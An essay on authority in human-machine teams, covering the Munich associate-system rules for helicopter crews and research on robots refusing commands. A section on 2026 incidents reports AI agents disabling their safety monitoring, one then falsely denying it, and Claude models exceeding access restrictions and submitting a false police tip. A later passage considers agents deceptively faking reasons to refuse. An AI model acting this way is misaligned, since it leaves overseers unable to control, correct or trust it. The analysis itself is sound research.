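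On either reading, the arrangement differs from ordinary supervisory control, because an associate keeps looking for what the mission needs when the pilot is too busy to give orders. A trusted subordinate would do the same if his superior had delegated the whole mission to him, but the superior would then normally leave the work to him. The pilot and the associate instead both keep working on the mission and pass tasks back and forth. Their relationship is therefore unusual, but this does not show that they are equals, and "heterarchical" misleads anyone who takes it to mean that they are.

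### Rival accounts of team structure

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, described an associate system differently in the same 2016 conference volume. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was software for the two-person crew of an attack and scout helicopter. Miller counted it as a worker in the Munich sense because it had information about the overall mission and the pilots' intentions. Yet he described its relationship with the pilots as largely hierarchical, with some cooperative elements. His example suggests that an agent can be a worker without being the human's partner, and that the relationship can vary by function.

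Miller therefore analyses each act of delegation separately. He asks, among other things:

- whether the human specifies goals, plans, limits or priorities
- how large a task he hands over
- how much the machine may do without asking again
- how far apart the order and the action are in time and space

When the helicopter met an enemy, for instance, the associate determined whether the pilots needed and wanted to react. It then had simpler tools search the terrain for places to hide, and decided whether the results were important enough to display. The pilots had authorised all this before the mission and could not stop a recommendation from appearing, but the task ended with the recommendation. The associate also prepared reports of enemy contact for headquarters. The pilots normally reviewed these before they were sent, but could authorise the associate in advance to send them without review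 under certain conditions, such as a high workload.

This account also explains what the human gives up. Miller and Raja Parasuraman had argued in 2007 that designers trade off the human's workload, the system's unpredictability to the human, and the combined competence of the human and machines. At a given level of competence, delegating more work reduces the human's workload but makes the system less predictable. An associate that starts tasks unasked should be especially hard to predict, which is why it matters so much that team members know one another's intentions. Miller's analysis is more precise than the Munich labels about what the machine may do and when. But he deliberately concentrated on hierarchical relationships, so his analysis is less useful for tasks that neither party has delegated to the other.

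In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues start from how the human and the machine depend on each other rather than which one ranks higher. They ask the designer to break the work into steps and consider who could perform each one, who could help, and whether the help is necessary or merely useful. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and influence in the other. In the helicopter example, the associate may be better at comparing slopes on a terrain map, while the pilot can see cattle in the field. The associate must show the pilot which sites it is considering, and the pilot must be able to rule one out before the associate finishes. These requirements apply whether the pilot is the associate's superior or its partner.

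The engineer Amy Pritchett has also called for designs that explicitly coordinate the roles of people and machines, instead of dividing a list of functions between them. She warned that such systems are harder to design than independent ones, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. She also criticised a gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation regulations. An analysis of dependence cannot close that gap, because it shows who depends on whom but not who should decide or who is responsible for the result. Designers who use coactive design to build the partnership may still need something like the Munich rule for disagreements about its purpose.

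*Human-Autonomy Teaming – an Evolving Interaction Paradigm* (Richards and Kaliardos, 2019) departs furthest from that rule. It suggests that as agents become more autonomous, authority may depend on the context of the task, with either the human or the agent leading the team towards a goal. This is closer to Crumley's heterarchy, in which the ranking can change. Whether it conflicts with the Munich scheme depends on what an agent may do when it leads. The scheme could accept an associate that coordinates a landing while the pilot carries out its requests, as long as the pilot can decline them. The Munich rule forbids the agent to order the pilot to land, because that would place it above a human, or to decide that the helicopter should abandon its passengers and go home, because that would be setting the objective.

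## What counts as defining the objective

Schulte, Donath and Lange bar a cognitive agent from defining the work objective, but they also expect an agent in the worker role to pursue that objective on its own initiative. To do this, the agent must decide many things for itself, such as which route to propose and which drone to send. The ban therefore works only if designers can distinguish decisions about the objective from decisions about how to reach it.

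### From objective to action

Suppose headquarters orders the helicopter crew in Rudnick's concept to bring six wounded people from a village to a field hospital by noon, without crossing a nearby border. The crew has three drones and an associate system. Between the order and the patients' arrival, people and machines have to settle five things.

| | Meaning | In this mission | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
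| Objective | The result that gives the work its purpose | Six wounded people reach the field hospital by noon | Headquarters |
| Constraint | A limit on acceptable ways of reaching the result | Do not cross the border; keep a fuel reserve | Headquarters, aviation law, air traffic control |
| Plan | A way to reach the objective within the constraints | Fly up the northern valley and land on the football pitch | The crew and the associate system |
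| Task | A piece of the plan that one party takes on | A drone reconnoitres the northern valley | Usually the commander |
| Action | A single step in carrying out a task | The drone turns left and points its camera at the road | The drone's agent and autopilot |

The associate system may assign tasks too, for instance by sending a second drone to look at the landing site.

The 2016 paper has no separate term for constraints. It treats airspace rules and clearances as information and fuel as a supply, all of which enter the work process alongside the objective. The rule refers only to the objective, so whether an agent may relax a limit depends on whether the designer counted that limit as part of the objective. The noon deadline is part of the flight's purpose if the patients need surgery by then, but it is a limit on how the crew does the work if headquarters merely wants the helicopter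 back for another job.

A little notation shows how close the two are. Let V(p) measure how well a plan p serves the objective, and let C be the set of plans that respect the constraints. The crew's problem is then to

choose p to maximise V(p), with p in C.

The human needs authority over both V and C, because a designer can express the same limit through either one. If C excludes every plan that crosses the border, an agent that crosses it has ignored its limits. The designer could instead drop C and give those plans an extremely low value of V. The crew would fly the same route, but an agent that chose to cross would now be acting on a different V, and so would have redefined the objective. Crossing would affect the people on the other side in the same way in both cases.

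### Authority, ability and freedom from control

Engineers often call a machine autonomous if it works for a long time without help. Schulte, Donath and Lange use the word more narrowly to mean the worker's authorisation to set its own work objective, which they reserve for the human. According to the 2009 paper, people commonly expect an autonomous system to pursue the mission, react to events, make plans and carry them out without human intervention, and modify the work objective if necessary. Only the last of these concerns autonomy in this narrower sense.

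The 2009 paper also describes setting one's own objective as a capability, whereas the 2016 paper describes it as an authorisation. This distinction matters more as software improves, because a designer may be unable to build a useful agent that can't form its own goals, but can still withhold permission to act on them.

An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also titled *Coactive Design*, separates two everyday meanings of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is the degree to which an agent can take care of itself, usually at a particular task. A robot may navigate without help, but only in an office. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside constraints, which for a robot usually means freedom from human input or intervention during a task. Johnson and colleagues put the two on separate axes because an agent may be able to do something without having the authority to do it, or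 have the authority without the ability.

An agent can need very little help or instruction and still have no authority over the objective. Johnson and colleagues mention a scale by the roboticist Holly Yanco that rates robots by how much human intervention they need. A remotely controlled robot scores zero and a tour guide robot 100 per cent. The tour guide may work all day without either help or instructions, but the museum decided that there would be tours, so the robot has no autonomy in the Munich sense. Conversely, a patient who cannot walk may decide to leave hospital, which sets the objective for the people who carry him out.

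Johnson and colleagues also draw on a finer breakdown by Cristiano Castelfranchi, which is closer to the Munich distinction. He argued that an agent can depend on others for any resource or power it needs between perceiving and acting, and that each of these is a separate dimension of autonomy. His list includes skill, planning and monitoring, and it separates discretion over plans from discretion over goals. An associate system would have wide discretion over plans and would choose subordinate goals, such as avoiding a collision, but not the work objective. The description "sets its own goals" is therefore little help in determining who is in charge, because it could refer to either kind of goal.

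People who use AI coding agents seem to divide decisions in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The planning category includes decisions about the objective (what to do and what counts as done) and about the plan (which approach to take), so Claude's 30 per cent share does not show how much of the objective it set. The study also left out non-interactive use, where agents may well decide more.

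### An objective that comes from above

The human worker does not usually set the objective either. Headquarters decided that the helicopter should fetch the wounded, and the crew had no part in that decision. It seems odd, then, to define autonomy as the authority to set one's own objective and still call the crew autonomous.

The commander's authority makes most sense as the power to decide what the order leaves open. Headquarters specified six patients, a hospital and a deadline, but a seventh patient may be waiting in the village, the hospital may have come under fire, or fog may rule out arriving by noon. If the crew can't reach headquarters to ask, someone on board has to decide what the mission now is, and under the rule that is the commander, not the associate system. He has more authority than the agent, but he still answers to headquarters for what he decides. Whether he or the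 agent may dispute the order itself is a separate question.

Some workers set their own objectives. A private pilot who takes off to look at the coast, for example, has no dispatcher. The 2016 definition allows for this, since under it objectives only "usually" come as orders.

Several people can also share the authority. Shively, Brandt and colleagues describe a NASA concept for domestic airline flights with one pilot on board in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*. The pilot and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for the flight, and in the paper's example of a diversion they agree on the new flight plan. The Munich rule puts a human above the software but does not specify which human. If the pilot and dispatcher favoured different airports, the software would have to wait for them to agree or follow a ranking set in advance.

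### Where the boundary runs

The objective of one process is a task in the process above it. Fetching the wounded is the helicopter crew's objective, but for headquarters it is one task in a relief operation. The same decision can therefore count as setting an objective or as planning, depending on which process the designer is describing.

Shively and colleagues apply the Munich scheme to an imaginary flight from San Francisco to Boston that develops a fuel leak. They name managing the leak as the work objective and a diversion to another airport as the output. In a second example, a flight to Chicago, the objective is to avoid a thunderstorm. Later in the paper, they describe the high-level objective as constant across such situations: to get the aircraft to the best possible airport for the airline, usually its destination, while maintaining safety. Suppose that an agent diverted the Boston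 flight to Cleveland on its own initiative:

- If the objective is to manage the leak, the agent has chosen a plan.
- If the objective is to fly to Boston, the agent has replaced it.
- If the objective is to reach the best airport for the airline, the agent has again chosen a plan.

The scheme limits how narrowly a designer can draw the boundary. A work system needs a human worker, so a drone with nobody on board cannot have a work objective of its own, however small the process the designer describes, and the orders it receives are always tasks.

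A designer faces no similar limit on how broadly to define the objective. An airline could define it as serving its passengers well. An agent could then choose destinations and cancel flights without changing the objective, so giving a human final authority over the objective would hardly restrict the agent. One precaution is to list before the mission which changes only a human may make, such as a change of patients, hospital or deadline. The list would apply however the designer defined the objective, but nobody could make it complete.

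### Routes, targets, vague orders and selected options

Replanning a route does not usually count as defining the objective. If fog closes the northern valley and the associate proposes the southern one, the same patients still reach the same hospital by noon. The decision is harder to classify when the options involve different trade-offs. In the thunderstorm example, air traffic control imposes a six-minute delay, and the pilot asks the automation how to absorb it. Slowing down would save fuel, but the storm might grow or move. Holding beyond the storm would burn more fuel but make further deviations less likely. The instruction to reach Chicago safely does not settle how much fuel a lower risk is worth. The automation presents both options, and the pilot chooses to hold. If the automation silently picked one, the destination would stay the same, but the automation would be deciding which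 of the airline's interests came first.

In the Munich group's 2009 scenario, a team of simulated armed drones had to destroy one target, and some air-defence missile sites became known only during the mission. The agents could attack such a site or plan a route around it. Attacking it would serve the mission they had accepted, so under the scheme it would be part of a plan. If they had bombed an unrelated ammunition depot along the way, they would have set a new objective. Many people would want a human to approve both attacks, but the ban on setting objectives ensures this only for the depot. To cover the missile site as well, the designer would have to add a constraint, for example that the agents must ask before attacking anything the order does not name.

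Some orders leave so much open that carrying them out means choosing the goal. If headquarters tells the crew to "help the people in the valley", the crew could evacuate them, bring them food or scout a safe road out. An associate that settles on evacuation and sends drones to look for landing sites is acting within the order, but it has largely defined the objective itself. A reasonable test is whether headquarters would regard two readings of the order as different missions. If so, the commander should choose between them. If they differ only in a detail, such as which side of the village to land on, the associate can choose. To apply this test, the associate needs a good idea of what headquarters cares about, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Asking about every ambiguity would be safer, but would bring back much of the workload that the associate is meant to relieve.

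An order can be clear without being detailed. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, Claude took about twelve actions in response to a typical prompt from an expert, compared with five for a novice's. Precise directions were one of the signs the classifier used to identify expertise. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can delegate a long stretch of work without giving up control of the goal.

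An agent can also influence the objective by choosing which options the human sees. In the fuel-leak example, the dispatcher asks an agent to plan the diversion. Shively and colleagues rate this agent as able to select an option itself. The dispatcher then sends a flight plan to the pilot, who inspects it and agrees. If the agent compared three airports and returned a plan for only one, both people could still reject the plan, but they might never learn how the other two compared.

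The human may not notice that the objective is in question. Suppose the associate offers the helicopter's commander three routes that would all get him to the field hospital after noon, and omits a second hospital that he could reach in time. He has final authority over the objective but sees no reason to use it, and because people tend to accept what a machine proposes, he is less likely to look further. The associate could explain what each option gives up and why it discarded others, and let him add one of his own. It cannot show him everything, since he relies on it to narrow the choice, but unless he can find out how it did so, his final authority covers only the options it shows him.

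### AI agents that stretched their instructions

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published cases that test the difference between objectives and limits. The agents in these cases worked on software and websites, not aircraft, and their developers were not following the Munich rule.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two incidents in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing other work. Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent, while making a repair, treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress security alerts. The other was migrating a program to match a reference version, and removed the monitoring to get a closer match. It then falsely told the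 user it had not.

The agent making the repair kept its objective, but treated a restriction on one job as permission on another. The migration is less clear-cut. If the objective was an exact match, removing the monitoring served it, and the agent's error was to disregard an unstated limit. A human engineer would probably have assumed that nobody wanted the safety monitoring removed. A misread instruction cannot explain the false denial, which also deprived the user of information he needed to correct the result. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but had no "satisfying explanation" for it.

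Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or reached data behind an access restriction. The cases identified by then had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

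In the notation used earlier, a persistent agent that finds no plan in C to complete the task looks outside C. The Munich group's 2009 drone agents would have dropped the commitment at that point, whereas Claude kept the goal and ignored its limits, which is not redefining the objective in the ordinary sense of the words. Still, someone who asked for data available at a certain level of access, and received data from beyond it, could fairly complain that the agent had rewritten the assignment.

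A model does what the Munich rule forbids when it pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed a group of more severe cybersecurity incidents and found no cases of it. The models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic nevertheless judged their actions misaligned. An agent can evidently do things that nobody authorised without changing its objective, so a rule that protects only the objective would miss much of the misconduct that AI companies have reported.

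One incident fits neither description well. Fortune reports that in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police later found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. People had set the objective but left the choice of tasks to the agent, so it could submit a false tip without replacing its objective or working around an obstacle.

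According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks some of the failures in its October report might not have happened if the evaluations had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on other defences, including alignment training and classifiers.

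## What counts as questioning the objective, and whether an agent should

Schulte, Donath and Lange forbid a cognitive agent "even" to question the work objective. Apparently the agent must keep its doubts about the mission to itself, whereas a ban on overriding its commander would still let it tell him he is making a mistake. The 2016 paper does not define "question", which could mean anything from a polite inquiry to a refusal.

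### From asking to obstructing

Suppose the helicopter's commander has accepted the order to fetch the six wounded people by noon. The associate system could respond in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Act | Example | Effect on the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | The associate asks which of two villages with the same name the order means | He answers, and the work goes on |
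| Reporting that the objective cannot be met | It reports that headwinds rule out arriving by noon | He learns that something has to change |
| Warning of a consequence | It points out that the flight will leave a second village without a helicopter until evening | He learns what the mission will cost |
| Objecting | It recommends flying to the second village instead | He hears a rival view, but keeps the associate's help |
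| Declining to take part | It stops planning the flight and tells him so | He has to fly the mission without its help |
| Obstructing | It sends the drones the wrong way or locks the flight plan | He may be unable to fly the mission at all |

The ban most likely covers objecting, and declining because of an objection. It can hardly cover the whole list. An agent in the worker role has to understand the objective, so it must be able to ask about an unclear order, and people would want an associate to mention headwinds. Obstructing already violates the human's final authority, so a separate ban on questioning would be redundant if it covered only that. The word "even" also suggests something milder than redefining the mission.

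On that reading, the designer has to separate warnings from objections, even though the two often rest on the same facts. The associate may report that two people in the second village are dying and that no other helicopter can reach them before evening, but it must not add that the crew should go there first. Most commanders would draw that conclusion themselves. A commander who is too busy to think about it might not, and the associate exists largely to help busy commanders.

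The sentence can also be read more mildly, as denying the agent only the *authority* to question the objective. The agent could still voice a doubt, but the commander could ignore it without giving a reason, and work would continue in the meantime. A first officer who challenges a captain, by contrast, can expect an answer. This milder reading fits better with the requirement that team members keep one another informed. The wording does not settle which reading is right, and the two would lead engineers to build noticeably different machines.

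Under both readings, the associate can challenge any decision about how to achieve the objective. For example, it can tell the commander that the northern valley is a poor route or that he has sent the wrong drone.

### Refusing for lack of means

The drone agents in the Munich group's 2009 paper could turn down a mission order if they lacked the resources for it. When the next step in the dialogue with the commander was the agent's own, the goal of continuing the dialogue became active. Only sending a message could achieve that goal, so the agent had to choose between agreeing and refusing. It did so by a simple rule:

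accept if required resources ≤ available resources; otherwise refuse.

An agent with one missile left would refuse an order that required two, and the commander could then give the job to another drone or change the order.

This comparison leaves out whether anyone *should* destroy the target. An agent that refuses because of it accepts the objective and reports that it lacks the means to achieve it. If the agent had enough fuel, weapons and time, it would no longer have this reason to refuse, but a challenge to the purpose would remain. The Munich group could therefore, without contradiction, let a subordinate drone refuse orders but forbid a partner to question the mission.

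In practice, it can be hard to separate whether an objective is feasible from whether it is worth the risk. Whether a helicopter has enough fuel depends on the reserve its designers require, and an agent with a large reserve will turn down rescues that a human crew would attempt. Its refusal appears to be a simple fuel calculation, but the size of the reserve reflects someone's judgement of how much risk a rescue is worth.

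A more sophisticated agent could also use lack of means as an excuse. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) uses the term "counternarrative intelligence" for an agent's ability to produce alternative narratives that support or justify its rebellion, sincerely or deceptively. An associate that opposed the mission but blamed a lack of fuel would be doing this deceptively. The 2009 agents had no opinions to hide, since their developers wrote the rule for accepting orders. With more flexible software, a ban on open objections might encourage hidden ones, although this is speculation.

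### Robots that reject commands

Other researchers have deliberately built machines that say no. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before accepting a command:

- knowledge: does it know how to do this?
- capacity: is it physically able to?
- priority and timing: can it do this now?
- social role: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
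- permissibility: would doing this violate a norm?

The 2009 drones checked roughly the second and third. The fourth is compatible with the Munich rule and arguably necessary for it, because an agent that took orders from anyone would not leave final authority with its commander. Only the fifth could lead a robot to challenge the purpose of an order that it can carry out and that comes from the right person.

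Briggs and Scheutz express the last two conditions in a single rule. A robot α adopts a goal φ when it has an obligation to pursue φ and no permission to refrain:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

A superior's wish normally obligates the robot, although the robot reserves some goals for an administrator. Under a safety principle, any agent may decline a goal that could harm someone, including the robot itself.

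They demonstrated the program on a small humanoid robot standing at an edge. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot refused, explaining that its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception and walked forward when given the command again.

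The two refusals came from different parts of the program. The first time, the robot adopted the goal but failed to carry it out. The second time, it had stored the fact that there was no support ahead, so its safety principle kept it from adopting the goal. The same drop first prevented the action and then became grounds for rejecting the command, which shows how easily a report about means can turn into an objection.

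The person also got what he wanted more safely because the robot had spoken up. But the robot accepted his promise without question, so a liar could have sent it over the edge with the same words. Briggs and Scheutz present the dialogue as a proof of concept. They had partly written the explanations by hand and had not yet evaluated the system with ordinary users. In later work, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that robots must be able to reject commands that violate norms and could harm people, and that the phrasing of a rejection matters as well as its timing.

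Aha and Coman, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argue more broadly for what they call AI rebel agents. They argue that protest, objection and rejection can support ethics and safety in machines as they do in people, and that many situations require them. They classify rebellion by whether it is open, whether it concerns the agent's own behaviour or someone else's, and whether the agent reacts to an order or acts first. An associate that openly declines a mission is reacting to an order and controls only its own conduct, whereas one that locks the pilot's flight plan is trying to control the pilot's conduct. This classification is a useful addition to a scale of strength because it shows how obstruction differs from a very firm refusal.

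*Artificial intelligent disobedience* likewise advocates giving AI teammates more room to depart from instructions so that they can make contributions of their own, and it proposes some initial limits. Guide dog trainers use "intelligent disobedience" to mean a dog's refusal to lead its owner into traffic. The dog disobeys a command to go forward without questioning where the owner wants to go. Much of what researchers call disobedience or rebellion is of this kind, and the Munich rule would allow it because the rule protects only the objective.

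### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put a price on obedience. In their model, a human and a robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what it is. The human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Each action a has measurable features φ(a), such as speed and safety, and the human's preferences θ say how much each feature counts, so the value of an action is

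R(a) = θᵀφ(a).

The human sometimes makes mistakes. In the main version of the model, the human orders action a with probability proportional to exp(R(a)/β), so better actions are more likely to be ordered, and a larger β means a more erratic human. The robot infers θ from the orders it receives. Suppose a commander has always preferred safe landing sites to fast ones, then hurriedly picks a site beside a power line. The robot may conclude that this was a mistake and land in the meadow instead.

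Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* Δ as the extra value the robot is expected to achieve over following the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. An ideal robot picks the action with the highest expected value given all the orders so far. Since the ordered action is always among its options, it cannot do worse on average than an obedient robot, so Δ ≥ 0. The ideal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, blind obedience gives the human less value on average. As the ideal robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best choice. Its advantage over an obedient robot is eventually larger when the human is more erratic, though it learns more slowly from such a human.

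These results assume that the robot's model of the human is right. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out part of what the human cared about. Those robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. For instance, a robot that has no information about the harvest will treat a commander's detours around wheat fields as errors and correct them. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

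One remedy was a probation period in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how often its model could explain a first order. If the model failed too often, the robot kept obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The theorem undermines the Munich rule less than it may seem to. The human in the model can choose the wrong action but is never wrong about θ, because θ represents his own preferences. A robot that disobeys him is still trying to give him what he wants. The result is therefore an argument against blind obedience to tasks, but it cannot show that an agent should ever question the objective.

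The model also leaves out conversation, since the robot can only obey or disobey. An associate that suspects a mistake can say so and let the commander decide, which could capture much of the autonomy advantage without taking control from him. Whether it should speak depends on a few quantities. Let p be the chance that the objection is right, a the chance that the commander accepts a correct objection, and G the gain if he does. Let c be the cost of the interruption, b the chance that he gives in to a mistaken objection, and L the loss if he does. Objecting is worthwhile on average when

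p·a·G > c + (1 − p)·b·L.

### When objections do harm

Time pressure raises c. With a missile approaching, even a short debate about the purpose of the flight could be fatal, which is a good reason to keep the agent quiet. But a crew usually receives its objective well before such moments, so the agent could raise its doubts before take-off.

Manipulation raises b. An agent can sway a commander by selecting the options he sees, or even by asking a question, the mildest act on the scale. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found in 2018 that robots could inadvertently shift human moral judgements by asking questions. Forbidding objections therefore cannot fully protect the commander's judgement, although an agent that argues for a conclusion probably puts more pressure on him than one that asks a question.

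The agent's own errors lower p. Headquarters may know that a rescue party is already on its way to the second village but be unable to say so over an insecure radio. The associate would then object confidently because it lacked that information. The robots with incomplete models likewise disobeyed most freely when they understood too little. An early cognitive agent had only the concepts its developers had written, so it would have had little useful to say about a mission. A ban on questioning would therefore have done little harm in 2016, but it does more harm as agents become better informed.

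Predictability also matters, because a commander who cannot be sure the associate will still be helping him in an hour may prefer to work without it. An agent that declines may cause this problem, especially if it stops halfway through a flight, while one that objects once and then helps does not. Requiring the agent to accept or refuse at the start, as the 2009 drones did, would reduce the uncertainty, but the mission may still change in the air.

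These arguments are stronger against declining than against objecting, and they hardly apply to a single, reasoned objection made before departure. They support limiting when and how often an agent may question the objective, but not banning it entirely.

### Rules for AI assistants

The companies that build general-purpose AI assistants have drawn the line elsewhere. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a new constitution that Anthropic announced in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

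Claude may also decline, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It need not give its reasons. It should not deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. An associate that refused a mission under this rule could not falsely claim that it lacked fuel. The constitution also warns against objecting too much. It criticises unrequested moral lectures, needless check-ins during simple tasks and refusals over unlikely harms, and treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback.

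Questioning an objective is different from obstructing human oversight. Askell and Carlsmith rank human oversight above Claude's other ethical principles when the two conflict. They say that when properly authorised people act as a check on AI, for example by telling Claude to stop, Claude should not actively undermine them, even if it is confident in its reasoning. Their reason is that training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs. They add that this does not mean "blind obedience", even to Anthropic.

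OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A model that declines a user's request because it would cross one of these boundaries is therefore obeying a higher authority than the user.

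The update added a section on human oversight. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the section says that a model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Reporting and warning are therefore part of the model's job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding when to object and when to continue working is often difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

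Both companies allow more than the strict reading of the Munich rule does. They put the firmest limit between declining and obstructing, while the strict reading puts it between warning and objecting. Part of the reason is that anyone can use a commercial assistant, including people who want to hurt others, so its developer needs it to refuse some requests. The Munich engineers could assume that orders would come from a trained crew within a chain of command.

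### An unlawful order

That assumption fails when the order is criminal. Suppose headquarters tells the helicopter crew to use its drones to find villagers who have fled into the hills, so that artillery can fire on them. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and German law, for example, forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. The Munich rule works well if the commander refuses, because his authority prevails and the associate cannot push him to comply. The difficulty arises if he obeys the order.

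An associate built to the strict reading would help him find the villagers. One built to the milder reading could tell him that the people in the hills are civilians and that the order is illegal, but it would still help him if he insisted. A drone using the 2009 request protocol would check the order against its fuel and sensors, then accept it.

Milli and colleagues' ideal robot would do no better, because their model represents only the interests of the human giving the orders. The robot might disobey if the commander's earlier orders suggested that he had misspoken. But if he really wanted the villagers dead, it would infer that aim and serve it, perhaps more efficiently than he had asked.

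A robot like the one Briggs and Scheutz built could refuse if its developers had given it a rule that connects finding people with harming them. But their safety principle covers possible harm to any agent, so the robot could also refuse to help with a lawful attack on enemy soldiers. A military version would need a much more precise principle, and the commander could still try to persuade it to comply by claiming that the villagers were fighters.

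Under the constitution, Claude should decline, since Askell and Carlsmith do not want it to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked, or to assist someone who clearly intends to hurt others. It should refuse openly rather than pretend to search while steering the drones elsewhere. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so a military model might follow other rules. A model following OpenAI's Spec would presumably decline too, because the Spec tells it to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

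The agent's refusal might not save the villagers, because the commander could still fly the drones himself. But it would make the crime harder to commit, as a human crew member's refusal would. If designers replace that crew member with an agent that can't refuse, they remove a safeguard that armies have relied on, because the commander needs one fewer person to agree with him.

The Munich scheme could restore part of this safeguard without letting the agent judge the mission by its own values. The law already limits what the crew may do, and the agent can treat it as a constraint, as it does fuel. If ordered to find the villagers, the agent would refuse and report that no lawful plan exists, just as it would report that no plan exists if a drone had run out of missiles. Its developers and their lawyers would have to write the constraint in advance, but the agent would still have to apply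 it. If headquarters described the villagers as fighters, the agent would have to decide whether to trust that description or the drones' camera footage.

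## How an associate system helps without taking command

Criminal orders are rare, and on most missions nobody disputes the objective. The everyday problem is how much an associate system may do without being asked. A system that waits for permission is of little use to a pilot too busy to give it, but if it does everything the mission seems to need, the pilot has one more thing to keep track of. The Munich group addresses this with rules, based on Reiner Onken's work in the early 1990s, for when and how much the associate should help.

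### From two requirements to three rules

In 1993 or 1994 (later papers differ on the date), Onken set out two basic requirements for a cockpit assistant. Lenz and Onken (2000) give an early wording in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*. First, the assistant must guide the crew's attention towards the objectively most urgent task. Second, if the crew understands the situation but has too much to do, the assistant must turn the situation into one that the crew can handle normally.

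Schulte, Meitinger and Onken amended both requirements in their 2009 paper, *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*. The assistant must now interpret the situation itself and "do its best by own initiatives", whereas the older wording required it to achieve a result. It should relieve the human only if it can reliably identify that he is overtaxed. They also made the second requirement optional, so an assistant that only directs attention still qualifies for the worker's role.

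In a 2010 monograph, Onken and Schulte turned the requirements into rules for a restrained team member. By default, the associate leaves the crew to do their job for as long as possible. Three rules say when it may step in:

1. If the human is not attending to the objectively most important task, guide his attention to it.
2. If he is overtaxed all the same, change the situation into one he can handle.
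3. If he is in principle unable to perform the task and failure would cost too much, take over the task as a last resort.

The third rule goes furthest, because it lets the associate do the human's work. All three rules concern tasks and take the objective as given. However, deciding which task is "objectively" more important still requires judgement. Two experienced captains might disagree about whether to answer the radio or study the map first, so the software needs some standard of importance. In the most fully developed version of the associate, that standard comes largely from the mission plan.

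### A model of the crew's work

In *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, Brand and Schulte (2021) built the rules into an associate for the kind of helicopter crew in Rudnick's thesis, in which one pilot flies and a commander guides drones. The commander has to follow events in several places at once, so the pilot has to do more of the work of running the helicopter.

To apply the second rule, the associate needs a measure of when a person is overtaxed. A single workload score would not be enough, because the associate also has to find out which tasks are causing the load. Brand and Schulte therefore describe a pilot's mental workload by four things:

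- the plan, meaning the objective and the tasks needed to achieve it
- the activity, meaning the tasks he is performing right now
- the demand that this activity places on his mental resources
- his typical behaviour during a task, and any departures from it

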